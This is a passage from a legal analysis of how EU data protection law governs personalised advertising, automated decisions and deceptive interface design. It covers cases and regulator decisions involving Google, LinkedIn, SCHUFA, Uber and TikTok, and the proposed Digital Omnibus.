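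Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree which of them will provide the information and to make the essence of that agreement available to users. The EDPB suggests linking to it from the advertiser's page on the platform or from a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button, which is separate from the advert labels that the Digital Services Act requires. People can exercise their rights against either company, whatever the agreement says.

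An advertiser may have to tell people about data collection before the platform does. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it. The CJEU held that the retailer had to inform visitors about the collection and transmission of their data, because these happened on its site. The retailer did not have to explain what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

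The guidelines also address advertisers that upload customer lists for a platform to match with its users. In one example, a woman emails a bank about a mortgage and decides not to become a customer, but the bank keeps her address and uses it to show her adverts on social media. The EDPB considers that she would not expect this and that the bank cannot rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB is more lenient where a bank tells a customer, when collecting an email address, that it will use the address to advertise related services and that the customer can object.

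The EDPB says that using the word "advertising" alone is not enough to inform users that a company is monitoring their activity to target them. Companies should tell users whether the platform or the advertiser builds a profile from their behaviour and which types of data go into it. Under the guidelines, an advertiser is not expected to explain why a particular message should work on the people it has chosen.

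### The Google and LinkedIn decisions

The French supervisory authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in January 2019 over personalised adverts. Two campaign groups, noyb and La Quadrature du Net, had complained within days of the GDPR taking effect. CNIL inspectors followed the steps a user takes to set up an Android phone and create a Google account. Google had split information about its processing purposes, storage periods and the data used for adverts across several documents, and some of it took five or six actions to reach.

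The CNIL also found the information too vague. Google described its purposes in general terms, such as offering personalised services, and did not make clear that consent was its legal basis for personalised adverts. The CNIL gave particular weight to the scale of the processing, which combined data from about twenty services. Users could not tell from the section on advert personalisation how many of these services, which included YouTube and Google Maps, were involved.

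Users' consent to Google's personalised adverts was invalid because it was uninformed. It was also invalid because Google had ticked the box for these adverts in advance, behind a "More options" button, and asked users to accept all its processing at once. Google appealed, arguing in part that the Irish authority should have handled the case. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the decision and the fine in June 2020.

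Ireland's DPC announced a €310 million fine on LinkedIn in October 2024, after an inquiry that also began with a complaint from La Quadrature du Net. It concerned behavioural analysis and targeted advertising, for which LinkedIn had relied on consent, contract and legitimate interests for different kinds of data and processing. The DPC rejected all three:

- LinkedIn members had not freely given specific, informed and unambiguous consent to the use of data from other companies.
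- LinkedIn did not need to analyse its members' behaviour or target adverts at them to perform its contract with them.
- The members' interests and rights outweighed LinkedIn's legitimate interests.

The DPC found separate breaches of the fairness principle and of Articles 13(1)(c) and 14(1)(c), because LinkedIn had not properly informed members about its legal bases. It reprimanded the company and ordered it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR.

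Both decisions show that transparency and legal basis are closely connected in targeted advertising. Google's consent was invalid largely because users did not know what they were agreeing to, and better wording alone would not have made LinkedIn's processing lawful. Neither authority required the company to explain how its adverts influence people. The CNIL wanted users to understand how much data Google combined, and the DPC's transparency finding concerned LinkedIn's legal bases.

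### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 and estimated that it would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Parliament and the member states, which meet in the Council of the EU, must agree on a text before it can become law.

The member states nearly settled their position in June 2026. Their draft negotiating mandate of 22 June marks up the Commission's wording article by article (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The trade association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a group of states led by Germany then asked for more time, and the Council took the item off its agenda. The states revised the text on 3 September and reached agreement on 21 October (Council of the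 EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The June draft shows how they approached the three articles that matter most here, although the wording agreed in October may differ.

| Provision | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(5), refusing requests | A controller can refuse or charge for a manifestly unfounded or excessive request | Adds access requests that abuse GDPR rights for purposes other than data protection | Adds requests where the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention |
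| Article 13, exemption from informing people | Covers only information that the person already has | Adds clear, limited relationships with businesses that do not use much data | Adds a similar exemption with more conditions |
| Article 22, automated decisions | Gives people a right not to be subject to them, with exceptions | Permits them under listed conditions | Keeps the wording as a right |

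The change to Article 12 matters because an access request is one of the few ways to discover an undisclosed profile. Someone might request their impulse score to write about the app or sue the company behind it. In *FT v DW* (2023), the CJEU held that a patient could get a free first copy of their dental records without giving a reason, even if they wanted it to prepare a claim against the dentist. The Commission's phrase "for purposes other than the protection of their data" could make such requests easier to refuse. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the practical impact speculative, since a request would still have to be manifestly unfounded or excessive before a company could refuse it.

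The Commission would also let a controller treat a request as excessive if the controller had "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was. In a note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), the Council presidency warned that lowering the burden of proof would affect people's rights and did not match recent CJEU case law. One example of abuse in the June draft is requesting data in order to demand compensation. Repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive.

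The new exemption in Article 13 is meant for cases like a craftsman and a client, where the client already knows who is using the data and why. Under the Commission's proposal, a business would lose the exemption if it passed the data on, sent it outside the EU, made automated decisions or created a high risk for people. The Council of the EU's draft would also exclude complex processing, large amounts of data and sensitive data such as health information.

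Both versions exclude profiling from the exemption only when it forms part of an automated decision. A small business with simple customer profiles might therefore try to use the exemption. The shopping app could hardly do so, because it analyses months of behaviour from many customers. The exemption does not change Article 14 or the right of access, so a company would still have to disclose inferred scores if *Másdi* applies to them.

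Under another proposed exception, a controller that reuses data for scientific research would not have to inform each person if this were impossible or took disproportionate effort, though it would have to make the information public. The Commission defines research broadly and allows it to serve a commercial interest. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that this blurs the line between research in the public interest and product development. A company that tests which offers work best on its customers might claim the exception. The June draft would make this harder by requiring research to be independent, methodical and verifiable.

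The Commission wants to change Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's apparent decision to drop this change, and Article 22 is again worded as a right in the June draft. However, a recital in that draft keeps the Commission's clarification that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which could allow more such decisions. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the June draft would extend Article 22 to ordinary targeted adverts.

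The rules on coded data could affect advertisers more than any of these changes. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that the Council kept the definition of personal data, but the September revision stated that coded data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. An advertising network that cannot identify people might therefore owe them no GDPR information, although the company that collected the data would still have to inform them.

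Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's October position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament has not yet adopted its own. Its members presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The draft would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the measures that ease compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Members have since proposed many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 on the GDPR and ePrivacy alone. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin.

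## When must a company explain how its automated system works?

A customer who learns that a company has profiled them still doesn't know how the profile works. The GDPR's strongest duty to explain applies to automated decisions. Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) set it out in the same words, and it has three parts. A bank whose computer approves or refuses loans might meet them as follows:

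| What the company must provide | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| The existence of automated decision-making | "A computer decides on your application without any involvement by our staff." |
| Meaningful information about the logic involved | "It compares your income with your debts and checks for late payments in the past two years." |
| The significance and envisaged consequences for the person | "If it refuses your application, you will not get the loan, but you can ask a member of staff to look at it again." |

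People should usually find this information in the privacy notice before the system makes a decision, and they can also ask for it after a refusal.

An account of "the logic involved" would reveal more about personalised influence than any other disclosure the GDPR requires, because the company would have to describe how its system uses a person's data to choose the message they see. However, all three provisions that require this account refer to Article 22, so a company can argue that it doesn't owe one unless choosing a message counts as an automated decision.

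### The three conditions in Article 22

The leading judgment on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that only the lenders made decisions.

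The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold together:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include profiling.
3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include SCHUFA's calculation of the score. Lenders drew "strongly" on that score, and according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

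Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on profiling, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely approves whatever the computer proposes does not meet this standard.

The third condition excludes most everyday uses of data. A decision has legal effects if, for example, it cancels a contract, denies someone child benefit or bars them from entering a country. The Working Party's examples of similarly significant decisions include those that affect someone's access to credit, health services, a job or a university place.

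The CJEU held that Article 22 prohibits decisions that meet all three conditions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. A company can make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. It must also let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company that uses profiles to persuade its customers would probably need their explicit consent. No law is likely to authorise the practice, and the Working Party does not consider a profile of a shopper's tastes necessary to deliver the shopper's order. Companies therefore have a strong reason to deny that Article 22 covers their targeting.

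### Does the duty extend beyond Article 22?

The three provisions require companies to disclose the existence of automated decisions covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", to explain their logic and consequences. Lawyers disagree about whether "at least" requires companies to explain other systems too.

On the broad reading, Article 13(2)(f) sets a minimum, and fairness can require an explanation in other cases. The opening words of Article 13(2) give this some support, because they describe the listed items as "necessary to ensure fair and transparent processing". Recital 63 also supports it, saying that people should be able to learn the logic of automatic processing and, "at least when based on profiling", its consequences, without limiting this to Article 22 decisions.

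On the narrow reading, the phrase means only that companies may explain more than they have to. The articles give no test for identifying the other cases. It would also be odd to make a company explain the logic of a system when the same sentence does not require the company to disclose that the system exists.

The CJEU has not ruled on the phrase "at least", but its reasoning in SCHUFA supports the narrow reading. The court assumed that the woman could not claim an explanation from SCHUFA under Article 15(1)(h) unless SCHUFA itself had made an automated decision. If "at least" covered other kinds of profiling, the court could have given her a right to that explanation without classifying the score as a decision. A company whose system falls outside Article 22 therefore has a good argument that it need not explain the system's logic, although it must still describe its purposes accurately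 and process the data fairly.

### Is a persuasive message an automated decision?

Personalised influence can usually meet the first two conditions. Selecting one message out of many for a particular user could count as a decision about that user under the CJEU's broad reading of the term. The selection is normally automatic. A marketing manager may approve the messages in advance, but nobody reviews which user gets which one.

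An advertiser could reply that the user still decides whether to buy. SCHUFA partly supports this reply, because the CJEU emphasised that the score played a "determining role" in the bank's decision, whereas people ignore most of the adverts they see. However, Article 22 is concerned with how a decision affects a person, and an influence that works through someone's own choices can still affect them badly.

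The third condition is the hardest to meet. In the Working Party's view, targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect in many typical cases. Its example is an advert for a mainstream online fashion shop aimed at women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35 who are likely to be interested in fashion. It lists four features that could change the result:

- how intrusive the profiling is, including whether it tracks people across websites, devices and services
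- what the people concerned expect and want
- how the company delivers the advert
- whether the company uses knowledge of the vulnerabilities of the people it targets

The last of these comes closest to manipulation. The Working Party gives the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans, accepts some of the offers and falls further into debt. A single advert would rarely do this much harm, so the word "regularly" suggests that an authority can consider the combined effect of many messages. The Working Party says automated influence on a child's choices and behaviour could also be significant enough, depending on the choices involved. It mentions online games that use profiling to target the players most likely to spend money.

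One of the Working Party's general tests is whether a decision can "significantly affect the circumstances, behaviour or choices" of a person. Read alone, this test could cover much successful manipulation, since manipulation aims to change behaviour. But the Working Party also says that effects count only if they are serious and comparable to legal effects. An unnecessary €15 purchase is hard to compare with a legal effect such as losing child benefit.

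A system that used signs of a gambling problem to time betting offers would probably meet the third condition, while an ordinary discount would not, even if its wording were manipulative. The shopping app's impulse score falls in between, because the app uses it to target a known weakness but the losses are usually modest.

Users can demand an explanation of the logic only if the effect is serious enough, but one factor in deciding that, whether the company exploits vulnerabilities, often depends on facts that only the company knows. Users can still request the personal data in their profile, because that part of Article 15 does not depend on Article 22. A supervisory authority can obtain all the information it needs for an investigation.

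### The EDPB on recommender systems

Article 22 may also apply to recommender systems, which choose and rank the posts, videos or products a user sees. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (final version, 17 September 2026) mainly concern the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In them, the EDPB says it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content through a recommender system is an Article 22 decision, notably when this can have serious consequences for individuals.

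The EDPB (2025) had included this passage in its consultation draft a year earlier, and companies objected. Meta accused the EDPB of "misapplying Article 22 GDPR to ordinary recommender system operations". The trade body Ecommerce Europe asked how far Article 22 applied to systems without legal or similarly significant effects. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) counted 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations. Civil society organisations wanted more caution because of the risks of large-scale personalisation.

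The EDPB kept the passage. It clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks and added a footnote in the advertising section to address criticism of a broad interpretation of Article 22.

"Cannot be excluded" is cautious wording in non-binding guidelines, but it makes it harder for a platform to claim that ranking content can never be an automated decision. The term could plausibly cover a video platform's repeated recommendations of extreme diets to someone with an eating disorder, but not its recommendations of match highlights to a football fan.

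### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out how much a company has to explain when Article 22 applies. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy enough. The CJEU ruled on the basis that this was an automated decision under Article 22. A small sum therefore does not seem to rule out a significant effect, although the CJEU did not examine that point.

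Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the operator had turned her down. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough. The Vienna city authorities rejected her application to enforce that ruling, and another court had to decide what she was entitled to.

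That court appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead held that people can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. Article 12 also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the company must explain the system even if it is complicated.

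The words "actually applied" rule out an idealised description. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable result it showed the customer and the profiling that led the operator to refuse her. A company that keeps changing its system would presumably need records of how the system worked on the day of a decision to explain that decision truthfully months later.

The CJEU derived these requirements largely from their purpose. People have the right to contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. In its press release on the judgment, the CJEU said that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

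### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

The judgment largely ended an academic dispute. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but that phrase does not appear in any article of the GDPR. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people a right to general information about how a system works, but not to the reasons for a particular result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, which can require more than a general description. In its guidelines, the Working Party took the narrower view of Article 15(1)(h).

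The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated system works and why it reached a particular decision about them. The court confined its ruling to decisions under Article 22. It did not extend the right to ordinary profiling, and it left open how detailed an explanation must be for other kinds of system.

The CJEU used Recital 71 to interpret a vague phrase in Article 15(1)(h), which is binding. This may encourage those who rely on Recital 60 in the debate about ordinary profiling, but their argument is harder to make. Recital 71 concerns the same decisions as Article 15(1)(h), whereas Recital 60 goes beyond the lists of required information in Articles 13 and 14.

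### A counterfactual for a credit score

The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation in which the company tells the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped develop the idea as a way to inform people without disclosing a whole algorithm.

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 400 points. It adds 100 points for a permanent job and 2 points for each month at the current address. It subtracts 50 points for each late payment in the past two years, and it lends to anyone who reaches 500. An applicant with a permanent job has lived at the same address for 20 months and has one late payment on record. The score is

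400 + 100 + (2 × 20) − 50 = 490,

so the lender refuses the loan. Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | Refused |
| No late payment | 540 | Accepted |
| 24 months at the address | 498 | Refused |
| 25 months at the address | 500 | Accepted |

The lender could write, "We would have accepted your application if you had no late payment on record, or if you had lived at your address for 25 months instead of 20." The applicant can check whether the late payment is an error and, if so, contest the decision. If the record is correct, the applicant knows that waiting five months could be enough, provided nothing else changes.

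This explanation is short and keeps the formula private, but it leaves out the permanent job, which counted in the applicant's favour. The lender could also mention only the address, and the applicant would then never learn about a mistaken late payment. The CJEU requires that people can understand which data the system used, so the lender should also list that data and mention every factor that could realistically have changed the result.

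### The equivalent for a persuasive message

The same method works for a system that ranks messages by how likely they are to persuade someone. For example, a user of a language-learning app may be about to cancel a subscription. The system can show one of three messages, and it predicts the chance that the user will stay after seeing each one. It has detected that this user often opens the app just before midnight to avoid breaking a run of daily lessons.

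| Message | Chance of staying, using the midnight visits | Chance of staying, ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| "You will lose your 214-day streak" | 34% | 15% |
| "Stay for half price for three months" | 26% | 26% |
| "Most learners at your level carry on" | 18% | 18% |

The system shows the streak warning because that message has the highest predicted chance of success. A counterfactual explanation could read: "We warned you about losing your streak because you often open the app just before midnight to keep it. If you didn't, we would have offered you half price."

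This is more informative for the user than a statement that the company personalises its messages, because it identifies the behaviour the system relied on and shows that the user missed a cheaper offer because of that behaviour. But it leaves out the system's goal. A user might assume that the app chose the message most likely to help them learn, when it chose the one most likely to prevent a cancellation. That goal is one of the principles the system applied, so a full explanation would have to include it. The company would also have to describe the consequences, for example that the user may keep paying for a subscription they meant to end.

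The company could write this without using the word "manipulation" or naming a psychological technique. The ranking depends on predicted responses, and an accurate description of the data, the goal and the alternatives would give most users a good idea of how the app was trying to influence them.

The company would owe this explanation under Article 15(1)(h) only if choosing the message were an automated decision. Choosing a message about a cheap subscription that the user can cancel the next day probably would not count. It could count if the service were expensive gambling and the system relied on signs of addiction.

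### How trade secrets limit the explanation

Companies often argue that their methods for scoring or ranking people are trade secrets. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model that predicts which message will persuade each customer could easily qualify.

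In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that a company cannot simply refuse to explain a decision on this ground. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person can see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. Recital 63 says that protecting such interests should not lead a company to withhold all information.

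The authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

A good explanation rarely needs to include the formula, which reduces the conflict between secrecy and transparency. The language app's company could tell the user about the midnight visits and its aim of preventing cancellations while keeping its model, source code and exact probabilities secret. It would have a weaker argument for hiding that aim, because the user needs to know it to understand the decision.

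However, the procedure can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's ruling in October 2019 and the CJEU's judgment in February 2025, and the case then returned to Vienna. Few people would pursue a company for that long to find out why they saw a particular message.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, had taken to the CNIL. The investigation concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

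The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the Uber practices that the Dutch authority classified as automated decisions. Uber's system temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and it deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The authority found no human involvement in these decisions, and their effect was clearly significant because drivers with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber.

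The authority found that Uber had violated the Article 22 prohibition and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, as Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped the violations. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the published summary of the decision does not divide the fine between the two findings, so it is unclear how much Uber would have paid for the poor information alone. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the maximum was 4%, or about €1.78 billion. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, in a case that arose from the same complaint.

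Uber's deactivations met the third condition of Article 22 much more easily than most persuasive messages would. Drivers could ignore the earnings messages that Susser and colleagues discuss and still keep their accounts. The Working Party's vulnerability factor would apply if Uber had used a driver's money problems to time such messages. The Dutch findings concern only the deactivations.

In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that Uber called the fine disproportionate and denied ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) adds that Uber says its current policies include human review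 and let drivers contest suspensions.

Uber has appealed, and the EDPB reported in October 2026 that there was no final court decision. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

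## Do deceptive interfaces breach the GDPR's transparency rules?

The duty to explain automated decisions seldom applies to everyday persuasion. Supervisory authorities have done more about privacy screens, where users learn how a company handles their data and accept, refuse or adjust that handling. They have fined companies for steering users on these screens and ordered them to change the design.

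The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) give the fullest account of the rules. They define a deceptive design pattern as an interface or series of steps designed to influence users into unintended, unwilling or potentially harmful decisions about their personal data, often for the platform's benefit. The guidelines are not binding and cover only social media, although the EDPB notes that cookie banners, online shops and video games can contain similar patterns.

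### The six families

The EDPB divides sixteen patterns into six families. The table gives one EDPB example screen for each family and the main provisions the screen breaches.

| Family | What the design does | Example screen | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading | Buries people in requests, information or options | A box blocks the feed and keeps asking a user who refused personalised adverts to accept them | Freely given consent, Articles 4(11) and 7 |
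| Skipping | Makes people forget about data protection or not think about it | A form asks for a birthdate, with "share it with everyone" already selected | Data protection by default, Article 25(2) |
| Stirring | Plays on emotions or uses visual nudges | "Hey, a lone wolf, are you?" appears above a request to share location | Fairness, Article 5(1)(a) |
| Obstructing | Makes it hard or impossible to get information or manage data | A link for withdrawing consent leads to another website with general advice about consent | Articles 12(1) and 7(3) |
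| Fickle | Confuses people through inconsistent design | Nine settings list the most private option first, and the tenth lists it last | Article 12(1) and (2) |
| Left in the dark | Hides information or leaves people unsure what will happen | "We've turned off your geolocation, but your location will still be used." | Article 12(1) and fairness |

All sixteen patterns also breach the fairness principle, which rules out processing that is detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person. The EDPB gives this principle an "umbrella function", so a deceptive pattern violates it even if the company complies with every other principle. In its *Typology of Deceptive Patterns Practices* (2026), which is based on the EDPB's list, the CNIL also concludes that every pattern runs counter to fairness.

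The EDPB groups deceptive design patterns by their effect on users, although the word "aims" in its definition suggests that an authority has to prove intent. Some of its examples could result from carelessness. In one, the "save" button on the desktop version of a site appears only at the top of a menu, so users assume that the site has saved their settings and move on. An authority could object to that screen under Article 12 without showing that anyone planned it. If manipulation requires intent, as Susser and colleagues argue, a ban on it would be harder to enforce than rules like Article 12.

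### How a company can publish information and still hide it

Suppose a social media company's privacy notice contains every item listed in Article 13. To read it, a new user has to open the general menu, find the right submenu and click on "privacy and data settings". The only link to the notice on that page is a tiny icon in one corner. The company can truthfully say that the notice is complete and that anyone can open it.

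The EDPB still considers this a breach of Article 12(1). Users are likely to overlook the icon, so the information is not easily accessible, however complete it is. The EDPB adds that a company that does not meet the requirements of Article 12 has given no valid information under Articles 13 and 14. It took a similar approach in the WhatsApp case, where it treated clarity as part of the duty to inform. If a company relies on consent, making the information hard to find can also invalidate that consent, as in the CNIL's 2019 decision on Google.

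Information that is easy to open can still be unintelligible. One of the EDPB's examples is a privacy policy of more than 70 pages with no headings or navigation menu. The company has invented the term "creation data" and explains it only in a footnote on page 67. In another example, a company tells users after a security breach that it accidentally made "special categories of personal data" public. The term is accurate and comes from the GDPR, but average readers don't know that it includes health data, so they will underestimate the leak. If a service is available in Croatian but its privacy notice is only in English, the EDPB considers that the company has not given Croatian users the required information.

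These rules limit the layered notices that the Article 29 Working Party recommended. The EDPB sets no maximum number of layers, because the right number depends on the service and its users, but it warns that more layers are more likely to discourage or mislead people. It is stricter about the steps people must take to use their rights. In one example, a user trying to correct personal data clicks through an account page, a question-and-answer page, the privacy policy and a dashboard, and finds a contact address only at the tenth step. A company that requires many steps should be able to show how they benefit users.

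### Pressure on people who understand the request

A user may understand a consent screen and still give in to pressure to accept. For example, someone might refuse personalised adverts when joining a social network. The network then regularly interrupts them with new consent requests, in which the button to accept is much easier to see than the option to refuse. The user may eventually accept just to stop the interruptions.

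The EDPB objects that the user cannot refuse without detriment, because every refusal leads to more interruptions. Consent that a company gets by wearing someone down is not freely given. The network is also unlikely to keep asking people who accepted whether they have changed their minds, although Article 7(3) requires that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give.

The EDPB treats a similar imbalance as unfair even when users are not asked for consent a second time. In its example, people who click "skip" to avoid entering their gender or contact list see an "Are you sure?" window, while people who enter the data do not. The question is clear and hides nothing, but it prompts only users who withhold data to reconsider.

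Other screens undermine consent by confusing users. One cookie banner in the guidelines begins with a link to a biscuit recipe and offers only an "okay" button. Users may think they are dismissing a joke, and the EDPB considers their consent uninformed. Another example is a switch that is green when off and red when on, which leaves users unsure whether they have agreed. The EDPB considers consent given this way ambiguous.

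The CNIL announced two fines involving consent screens in September 2025. It fined Google €325 million, partly because Google encouraged people creating an account to choose cookies for personalised adverts over cookies for generic ones. Google also failed to make clear that people had to accept advertising cookies to use its services. The fine also covered adverts that Google placed among Gmail users' emails without their consent. The CNIL fined the online clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its website kept placing cookies after visitors had clicked a button to refuse them all.

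The CNIL formally based both fines on the French law that implements the ePrivacy Directive, but they are relevant to the GDPR because the conditions for valid consent are the same under both laws.

### Why the EDPB found TikTok's pop-ups unfair

Many people keep whatever setting a company has chosen for them. Article 25(2) therefore requires companies to process, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose. The EDPB allows a platform to highlight one option, but only the one that is most restrictive about personal data.

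Ireland's DPC examined how TikTok treated children between 31 July and 31 December 2020. When users aged 13 to 17 registered, TikTok showed them a full-screen message about public and private accounts, with a prominent "Go Private" button and the option to "Skip". TikTok argued that this was a "pro-privacy nudge" and that some teenagers had good reasons to want a public account, such as building a following.

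The DPC interpreted the screen differently in its full decision, *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* (2023). A child who pressed "Skip" received a public account, and the DPC reasoned that there would have been nothing to skip if accounts had not been public by default. Anyone on TikTok could then see what the child posted, and people who had not registered could see some of it. TikTok could instead have made accounts private by default and offered a "Go Public" button, and the DPC did not see how this would have harmed teenagers who wanted an audience. It thought the default appeared to be a deliberate choice to maximise engagement and sharing.

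A second disputed screen appeared when children posted a video. The EDPB (2023) describes a "Post Now" button on the right in bold, darker text, beside a lighter "Cancel". A child who wanted to keep the video private had to cancel, then look for the privacy settings and switch to a private account.

The DPC had not originally proposed to find either screen unfair. According to its summary, also titled *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited*, the draft decision of September 2022 covered other breaches, including breaches of data minimisation, data protection by default and the duty to inform. The Berlin authority, which also represented the authority of Baden-Württemberg, asked for an additional finding on dark patterns. The DPC could not agree with the other authorities and referred the dispute to the EDPB.

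The EDPB sided with Berlin in its binding decision of 2 August 2023. It found that neither pop-up presented the options in an objective and neutral way. TikTok had made the more private options harder to choose and left the consequences unclear, particularly for children. Choosing "Skip" also affected a child's privacy in other ways, such as making comments on the child's videos accessible. The EDPB concluded that TikTok had breached the fairness principle and instructed the DPC to order the company to eliminate these designs.

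In its final decision of 1 September 2023, the DPC fined TikTok €345 million, reprimanded it and gave it three months to comply. The fine covered more than manipulation. The EDPB told the DPC to add the finding of unfairness and to extend its compliance order, but neither authority mentions in its summary an instruction to raise the fine, which the EDPB had given in the WhatsApp case.

The DPC separately found that TikTok had not given children enough information, in breach of Articles 12(1) and 13(1)(e), according to the law firm Matheson in *DPC fines TikTok €345m for GDPR violations concerning children's data*. Article 13(1)(e) concerns the recipients of personal data, who for a public account could be almost anyone. TikTok could have corrected this breach by explaining public accounts properly, but the labels and layout of its buttons could still have been unfair. A deceptive interface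 can therefore breach the fairness principle even if the company has given users all the required information.

It is difficult to tell how strongly the pop-ups influenced children, because the DPC left the numbers of under-18s with public and private accounts out of the published decision. The EDPB's summary relies on the design of the screens rather than measurements of what children chose. Companies often have better evidence. The EDPB's guidelines suggest that companies can use A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of a screen, to help demonstrate compliance. An authority could use such tests to show that a design steers people.

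TikTok disagreed with the decision, particularly the size of the fine, and said it had dropped the features long before, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok fined €345m by Ireland's data regulator for violating children's privacy* (2023). It then asked the Irish High Court to quash the DPC's decision, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenges €345m DPC fine for violations of child privacy rules* (2023). It also asked the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the EDPB's binding decision. The notice of that action, *Case T-1030/23* (2023) in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four arguments, including that the EDPB erred in law when it found the two pop-ups unfair.

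The CJEU's WhatsApp judgment of February 2026 makes it easier for TikTok to have that argument heard, because it confirmed that companies can challenge such binding decisions in the EU courts. No ruling on the pop-ups appears to have been published by early December 2026. Until there is one, the finding of unfairness is the authorities' view of the law, which the courts may reject.

### From privacy settings to purchases

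Unlike TikTok's pop-ups, which steered a choice about personal data, the countdown at 23:30 steers a choice about spending money. The EDPB's definition of a deceptive design pattern covers only decisions about personal data, and its guidelines leave other harmful designs to authorities such as consumer protection and competition regulators. The TikTok decision and the two French fines therefore give little direct support to a duty to tell people that a company is steering their purchases, attention or opinions.

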